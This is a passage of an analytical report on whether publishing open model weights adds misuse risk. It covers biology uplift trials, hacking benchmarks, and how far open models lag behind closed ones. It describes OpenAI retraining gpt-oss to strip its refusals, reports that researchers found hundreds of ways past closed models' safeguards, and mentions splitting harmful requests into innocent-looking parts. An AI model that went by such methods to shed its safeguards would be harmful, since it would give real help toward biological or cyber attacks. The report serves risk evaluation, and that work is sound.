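| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several closed models with safeguards | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Assignment only partly random |
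| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Unreleased frontier model | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Nobody revised without the model |

Llama 3 405B is the only model in the table with open weights, and Meta's employees used it as a chatbot, without retraining it. Wan and colleagues used a version without refusals for a separate phishing test, but don't specify whether the hacking trial used the same one. Gupta and colleagues don't specify whether their model refused requests either. OpenAI's experts clearly had a model without refusals, and some participants in an earlier Anthropic trial apparently did too. Gupta and colleagues list that trial as having 30 experts, three arms, and both safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions of Claude 3. That design could show how much refusals hinder people, but with about ten people per arm it could detect only a very large difference,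 and Anthropic found no significant uplift.

The control groups could use the web but usually not language models, and OpenAI disqualified anyone in its control group who used one. None of the control groups had existing open models, so the trials estimate the effect of language models in general.

This limits what a large effect can show about a release, but a small effect would be more useful. If existing models don't make people worse at a task, a new model's uplift over existing tools can't be greater than its uplift over the web alone. A trial that convincingly ruled out a sizable gain over the web would also rule out a sizable gain from the release. None of the non-significant results in the table is precise enough to do that, and most come from models that were surpassed long ago.

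### From a good score to a successful attack

A real attack can fail at any step, while a quiz gives credit for each right answer. Suppose that a task has three steps, that a novice's chance of getting each one right is 5 percent without a model and 17 percent with one, and that he gets a single attempt at each. If the steps are independent, his chances of getting through all three are

0.05³ ≈ 0.01% without a model and 0.17³ ≈ 0.5% with one.

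The model makes him about 39 times as likely to succeed, far more than one would expect from the quiz scores, yet he still fails 99.5 percent of the time. He would do better if he had several attempts and a way to recognize his mistakes. Neither the ratio nor the difference in quiz accuracy translates directly into the chance of a successful attack.

Plans cover the whole chain of steps, but experts have to guess whether they would work, and their guesses may differ widely. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, technical specialists gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorism and security gave the same plans 19.6 percent. The plans fell below the trial's 4 percent threshold only because the researchers used the lower estimate.

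The technical specialists' estimates for chemical attacks also fit poorly with the historical record. They gave the plans about an 11 percent chance of delivering the weapon and about the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause mass casualties. In the records that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers released a chemical agent in 214 plots, but only 11 of these caused 100 or more casualties. The comparison is rough because some attackers may not have wanted so many victims, but it suggests that the specialists underestimated how often an attack fails after the release.

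Scores may also rise because models write longer answers. OpenAI warns that its completeness scores may partly reflect this, since people working from the web don't write down every detail they find. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, written responses averaged 92 words with models and 41 without. Graders can prefer a longer answer without knowing where it came from, so hiding who had a model doesn't solve the problem.

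The scoring rules also affect the results. Gupta and colleagues told graders to judge each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, and to judge the whole plan separately. OpenAI gave no accuracy points for advanced steps if the participant had missed a preliminary one. A plan with one fatal early mistake could score well on most stages under Gupta and colleagues' rule but very badly under OpenAI's.

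An attacker with a perfect plan still has to do the physical work. OpenAI was surprised by how easily people could find detailed instructions on the web, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which includes only 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, few novices succeeded, whether or not they had a model. A model could therefore improve plans a great deal while adding little to the harm people do.

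The trials may also understate the danger, because a determined attacker can take months, ask for help and start again after a failure. OpenAI gave its participants five hours, and Gupta and colleagues gave theirs six to write a plan.

Hacking trials avoid the problem of guessing, because a participant either breaks into the practice system or doesn't. But nobody watches the system for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who defend the system during the attack, although such tests would cost more and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

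## Trials in the laboratory

Researchers can test practical biology skills by asking novices to make something harmless that takes some of the same skills as making something dangerous, and then measuring what they produce. This way, researchers don't have to guess whether a written plan would work. There are few such trials because they need a staffed laboratory and weeks of people's time.

### Eight weeks at the bench

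Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six participants could use only the web, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. About half the participants came from biological fields, so many had some background in the subject even though they were new to laboratory work.

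The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though with low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

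| Task | Web only | Web and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
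| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates is so wide that the models may have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by two and a half.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed significance (p = 0.059) in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit; a two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant (p = 0.025), with 79.7 percent of those with models succeeding against 62.5 percent of those without. But Hong and colleagues tested four separate tasks without correcting for the number of tests,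 and this result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted every task, so a slightly abler group would lead on almost every step. By chance, 15 people in the group with models had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 7 in the other group. But the two groups scored nearly the same on a reasoning test, and those scores predicted success at growing cells better than prior experience in biology did.

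A separate analysis used only the furthest step each person reached, to avoid counting the same progress repeatedly. The estimated probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Part of this benefit was help with getting started. In the DNA task, people with models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones.

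Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why so few people succeeded

Hong and colleagues had based their planning figures, 18.8 percent success with the web alone and 40.4 percent with models, on estimates for each task. Their estimate that 53 percent of the web-only group would succeed at growing cells was almost exactly right. Their estimates for the same group of 58.5 percent for assembling DNA and 42 percent for producing the virus were both more than three times too high.

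Outside experts also expected too much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people taken before the results came out. The median forecast was 12 percent success with the web alone and 27 percent with models. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

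Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12.4 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to a rise to about 17.5 percent.

The trial was more informative about the absolute difference. The 95 percent interval for the change in the core-task completion rate runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This is good evidence against the gain of more than 21 points that the planners had assumed, at least for novices given eight weeks and mid-2025 models. But it does not rule out a doubling of the completion rate, because a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent is a gain of only 6.6 points.

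Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at each task. That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. For the web-only group it gives

0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 ≈ 1.2%,

or about one person in 76, whereas five people succeeded. Those who managed one hard task were evidently much more likely to manage the others. Multiplying average success rates can therefore badly underestimate how many novices will get through a whole sequence, because a few capable people account for most of the completions. A model that helped only those few could matter a great deal for misuse while barely changing the averages.

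### What pooling the tasks can repair

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It allowed the effect of the language models to differ between tasks but pulled the estimates toward a common average, and it accounted for differences in skill between participants. For the core tasks, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that interval.

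The most frequently quoted figure, a risk ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), is a prediction for a hypothetical new task of the same general kind. It does not describe the chance of completing the core tasks, and its upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. Under the model, the probability that this ratio is above 1 is 85.5 percent.

Pooling made the estimate for the core tasks more precise. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the interval is about half as wide as the one from the main outcome alone. Without pooling, the same precision would have required roughly four times as many participants.

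However, the extra precision depends on assuming that the models' effect on one task is evidence of their effect on another. More than three-quarters of all successes came from measuring liquids and growing cells, the two easiest tasks, so much of the information comes from them. An attacker is more likely to get stuck on the harder tasks. If models help people grow cells but mislead them about DNA, an average across tasks won't show how many people could finish the whole sequence.

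Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the fact, which also gave them some freedom to pick a favorable method. They limited this freedom by comparing four versions of the statistical model and selecting the one that best predicted data not used to fit it. The other versions gave similar pooled results. These checks make a biased choice of model less likely, but they can't show that an average over tasks is the right quantity to estimate. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is a reasonable guess at how much mid-2025 AI models helped with an ordinary laboratory task, and it is useful for planning the next trial, but it can't settle the question that the main outcome left unanswered.

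### Wrong advice or untrained hands

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly under supervision. If lacking this knowledge is what holds novices back, a better language model won't help them much, whether its weights are open or closed. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) explains the trial's result this way. It contrasts Hong and colleagues' results with the large gains Zhang and colleagues found on written questions, and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

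*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, examines the DNA task more closely. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before doing any physical work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA would fit together and how to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it required no manual skill.

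Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and 12 went on to succeed. That suggested that most people failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another 4 used the wrong method. Only 29 had a design that could have worked, so the success rate for the physical part of the task was not

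12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%, but possibly as high as 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of these failures to wrong advice from the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did.

The wrong advice may have lowered the success rate. If all 60 people had started with a workable design and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with the 18 percent who succeeded with the web alone. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized the right design may also have been better at lab work. If the 31 who did not recognize it had succeeded only half as often, the total would have been about 24 percent.

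Better advice on assembling the DNA would not have changed the main outcome much. That outcome required completing all three core tasks, including producing the virus, which only 14 people with models managed. Even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly, at most 18 percent could have completed all three. The limit might have been somewhat higher if people had spent the time they saved on the virus.

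The results for growing cells also count against a simple tacit-knowledge explanation. The task requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which are standard examples of skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the web-only group taught themselves well enough to succeed. Growing cells was also the core task with the clearest sign that models helped. Models seemed to help least with assembling DNA, even though it includes a purely computational step.

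Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed. Participants also preferred YouTube, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped in a way that text did not. The reanalysis shows that the trial overstated the importance of practical skill in one task, but not that novices with a 2026 model would succeed. A model that answers correctly when researchers test it may still fail to help a novice who leaves out a crucial detail or ignores the answer.

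*AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview with Richard Moulange about AI and biosecurity, cites a test of troubleshooting in virology in which experts scored 22 percent in their own specialties and the best models scored about 45 percent. This is strong evidence that models can diagnose problems that people once learned about mainly from colleagues. It is weaker evidence for the argument some people make that AI has already overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier, because somebody has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the question. Novices at the bench have to do that themselves, and may not know that anything is wrong.

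Experienced scientists are also skilled at deciding what to do next, and models from the autumn of 2026 were still uneven at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents met about 40 percent of the grading criteria. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

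An attacker might also avoid the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The failures at the bench in Hong and colleagues' trial would then matter much less, and the quality of the model's advice would matter more.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web and OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Each participant could try twice.

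| Result | Web only | Web and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced protein that a laboratory test confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but with five people per group, even a difference of three people would not be statistically significant. Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do alone.

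Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have researchers record in detail what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage. In early trials, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. They add that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a yes-or-no decision, so a single answer matters less than understanding how AI changes people's behavior.

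The Los Alamos researchers are right about the value of detailed records. Rodriguez and colleagues found the wrong DNA designs only because Hong and colleagues had kept notebooks and conversations. A significance test on the success rates could not have revealed the wrong designs. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. This would have helped in the larger trial, where people who couldn't grow cells never got to try producing the virus.

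Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and assign them at random. With five people per group, one unusually able participant changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and careful observation can't establish how that person would have done without the model. Researchers can report the estimate with its confidence interval and use the detailed records to explain it, without treating statistical significance as decisive.

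Publishing weights is also a yes-or-no decision, and a description of people's mistakes doesn't provide an upper limit on the uplift.

The rule that Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest for sample size doesn't provide one either. They propose dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe a kind of success that happens about 1 percent of the time. But an attacker's persistence has no necessary connection to how often a model makes the difference. And if 1 percent of people would succeed, the chance of seeing at least one success among 100 is only

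1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even then, researchers would need a control group to know whether that person succeeded because of the model.

### From closed models to open weights

Both trials used only closed models. Hong and colleagues' design comes closest to comparing a model whose refusals have been removed with the web alone, because the safety classifiers were off, though the models may still have refused some requests. The limit of about seven percentage points on the gain in completing the core tasks applies to models of that generation.

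Leading open models have probably passed that generation, because the trial ended more than a year ago and Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by less than a year. In September 2026, a biologist graded several models' reports on a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. He gave 85 percent to the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75 percent to Claude Opus 5, which is much newer than any model in Hong and colleagues' trial (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). One question and one grader can't establish a ranking, but the result fits the general trend. A developer publishing weights now therefore can't assume that the effects will be as small as those found in 2025.

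The open models answered the question without anyone removing their refusals, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused it. For ordinary laboratory questions like this one, using base weights might do little to reduce the refusals a misuser meets, and could make the model much harder to use. Many of Hong and colleagues' participants struggled to get accurate help even from models designed to follow instructions, so novices like these would probably do better with a model's tuned version than with its base version. The trials provide no evidence about people who can retrain a base model, or about trained biologists.

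Testing a base release directly would take a larger trial. Researchers would need about 320 people per arm, or nearly 1,300 for four arms, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent with a two-sided 5 percent test. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. At the same cost per person, the four-arm trial would cost about $16 million. It could cost much less, because most of the costs are fixed, according to the same post.

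Researchers can run a trial with fewer participants if they measure how fast people progress as well as whether they finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and had them speed up a program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A laboratory trial could compare base and tuned weights in the same way, although speed in a harmless task measures misuse less directly than success does.

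Timing is harder to fix. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, proposes in his METR post that researchers run such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial found a large effect, companies could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. He notes that this doesn't work for irreversible releases. However, a developer of open weights could start testing the base version early, since it exists before post-training begins.

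## Comparing what models can do instead of what people achieve

Few developers will postpone a release for months to run a trial with more than a thousand people. A cheaper method, which needs no participants, is to estimate the most that a misuser could do with the new model after adapting it, and compare this with what he could do with existing models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that one simulated attack on a company network with the open model GLM-5.2 costs about $46 in computing, not counting the cost of building the simulation.

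Let C(x, b) be the highest score that someone with budget b can get from model x on a test of a dangerous skill. If w is the new model and a is the best existing model for that person, the release raises the best score within his reach by

max[0, C(w, b) − C(a, b)].

The increase in the capability available to a malicious user can't be negative, because he can ignore a newly released model that is worse than the ones he already has. The size of the increase depends on his budget, since a state agency can train a model further, while a lone amateur may only be able to prompt it. This comparison measures only the model's skill, and novices in the laboratory trials achieved less than one would expect from benchmark scores.

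### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find C(w, b) for a large budget. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical misuser who has technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and who can't build a comparable model from scratch but can train gpt-oss further. To simulate this misuser, OpenAI applied its own best training methods to the larger gpt-oss model. It trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities, and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking.

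In biology, OpenAI compared the result with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
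|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four outside tests by SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

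Most of the improvement from retraining came from removing refusals and better use of the web. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model outscored human experts.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would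 probably reveal the attack.

OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

gpt-oss scored below o3, which is evidence that it was under OpenAI's absolute limit, but only the comparison with open models is relevant to marginal risk. In that comparison, OpenAI retrained its own model but not its rivals', so it compared C(w, b) with C(a, 0). Since further training can only raise the best score a misuser can reach, C(a, 0) is no greater than C(a, b), and the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This makes the finding that gpt-oss had only a small lead in biology more convincing.

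The evidence on hacking is much weaker, because o3 was the only comparator. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later published scores for several open models on two hacking benchmarks. gpt-oss scored 49.5 on one and 42.2 on the other, compared with 35.5 and 36.0 for DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's release may therefore have given the public a noticeably better hacking model than it had, even though o3 was better still. CAISI's figures don't settle this, because they leave out Qwen3 Thinking and the version of Kimi K2 available at the time.

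OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and METR (2025) reviewed the method at OpenAI's request and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited these to improvements it could make within 14 business days to how it drew out or measured catastrophic capabilities, so METR was not judging whether to release the model. Transformer criticizes OpenAI for making that decision without outside oversight, and DeepSeek and Alibaba for publishing similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

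### How far open models trail in hacking

Government testers also publish comparisons, which do not depend on the developer's own tests. They usually express the result as a lag. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones at hacking. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a group of longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model Z.AI had released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released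 between January and September 2025.

The lag may be longer on networks because a multi-step attack requires persistence and planning as well as hacking skill. AISI could not tell which of these GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the company Irregular, also found the model strongest on short, self-contained tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate by a different method, borrowed from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

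P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI chose the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks, which let it place models on one scale even if they had not all taken the same tests. GLM-5.2 was close in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading closed models reached step 28.5. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models gained full control for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

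Averages can hide what matters most to an attacker, who may need to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If its true success rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of at least one success. One success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, though, which could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and a real one might notice the first failed attempt.

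Cheap models make repeated attempts more practical. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with the closed model. However, repetition won't help with a step that DeepSeek's model can never do.

### Tests since August 2026

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open model on an index of hacking ability from the research organization Epoch AI, and that it matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

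Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. Developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This is better evidence of usable skill than solving a puzzle, although an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

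In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published on November 4. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open model to reach that level and concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

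The risk from open models can grow even if they stay five months behind closed ones, because they still improve as fast. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved another AISI network in every run they completed, even though its designers had planted no route for an attacker to find (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). If the lag holds, people will be able to download models with this ability in the first half of 2027.

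The lag also depends on what researchers measure. Raschka (2026) used an index of general capability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best publicly available closed model when Kimi's weights were released. By December 3, he put the gap at 93 days because no open model had overtaken Kimi in the 29 days since its release. Epoch AI used its own general index and found an average lag of four months for the leading open models of early 2026.

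| Open model | What the test measured | Lag when the open model came out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | About 5 months |
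| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability (Raschka) | 64 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's longer lag in hacking may be partly deliberate. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks. But the two figures come from different tests, so the difference could have other causes.

These estimates may make open models look further behind than they are, because AISI did not try to adapt them as OpenAI had adapted gpt-oss. Easy benchmarks have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on several hacking benchmarks, which hid a large difference between them. An open model that also scored near the maximum would seem to match the better of the two, so its measured lag would be too short.

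### Closed models that the public cannot freely use

A release may add significant risk even if the model trails the leading closed ones by several months. AISI and CAISI ran their capability tests on versions of the closed models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. These tests measure what the models can do, which helps predict what open models will do later, but they don't measure what a misuser can do with a closed model today.

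GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety organization SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, though it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. Those refusals offer little protection because anyone who runs the weights can remove them.

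Kimi K3 illustrates the problem. On the simulated network, it finished 11.5 steps behind the leading closed models, but six steps ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for hacking. Let u be the step that a misuser can reach with closed models despite their safeguards. Kimi K3 then raises the furthest step he can reach by

max[0, 17 − max(11, u)].

He gains six steps if the safeguards stop him early, and nothing if he can get past step 17 with a closed model anyway. The 28.5 steps that closed models reached without safeguards are an upper limit on u, so using that number gives the smallest possible estimate of what the release added. But a developer who wants to show that a release is safe needs the largest plausible estimate.

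OpenAI's study of gpt-oss has the same weakness. OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what someone could get by tricking o3 or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The limit is reasonable, but gpt-oss performing below it is not evidence of low marginal risk.

Setting u to zero would also be wrong. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of methods that could get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers would have to measure u by giving skilled people the public versions of closed models and a fixed amount of time. They would also have to include the risk of losing an account or being reported, which someone running open weights doesn't face.

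Even with the filters off, a model may refuse to answer some questions, which can distort its capability score. SecureBio had to account for this when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, because Claude Opus 4, one of the comparison models, refused more than 90 percent of a test on dangerous pathogens. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers shows roughly what someone would get by asking plainly. Excluding them comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge, but the questions it answered may be easier than the ones it refused. A comparison between base weights and a closed model should report both scores, because the base model hasn't been trained to refuse and the closed model may refuse often.

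Moonshot's release rule also compares new models with closed ones. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this rule, it could publish a model far better at hacking than any other downloadable model, as long as some closed model was better.

### Turning a lag into an effect

Suppose that people would do r units of extra harm a month with a new open model, and that an equally capable open model would arrive L months later whatever the developer decides. Releasing the first model adds harm only until the second arrives:

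M ≈ r × L.

If people do 10 units of harm a month with the model, and would have waited five months for the same capability without the release, the release adds 50 units. Counting all the harm over two years would give 240 units, but 190 of those would have happened anyway, because the release only makes the capability available about five months earlier.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, applies similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept restricted. He had argued that public access to its weights would have been more like an acceleration than a step change, because GLM-5.3 reached the same level in August. He still largely held this view at the end of October, but a wave of serious security flaws that month had made him nervous about it. The length of the acceleration is also uncertain. It would have been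 less than five months if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. However, Epoch AI's index places GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In that case, open models may not have caught up until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, about seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

The 4-to-7-month lag measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, so it is the right value of L only for a developer considering whether to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones. If a developer's model is already behind, L is the time until another open model matches it, which may be much shorter. For example, GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, and Moonshot planned to release the weights of the more capable Kimi K3 by July 27, about six weeks later. GLM-5.3 followed about a month after that.

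The calculation assumes that the later model is just as useful for the crime in question and no harder to run. A model that needs a rack of expensive processors does not replace one that runs on a single machine. The calculation also assumes that the later developer's plans don't depend on this release. If rivals learn from the published weights, they may catch up sooner, and the observed wait will be shorter than the true L. If they decide to remove hacking skills or keep their weights closed, an equivalent model may arrive much later or never. China's proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools could also delay or prevent its release. If the rival publishes only because it expects this developer to, neither developer can treat the other's release as inevitable.

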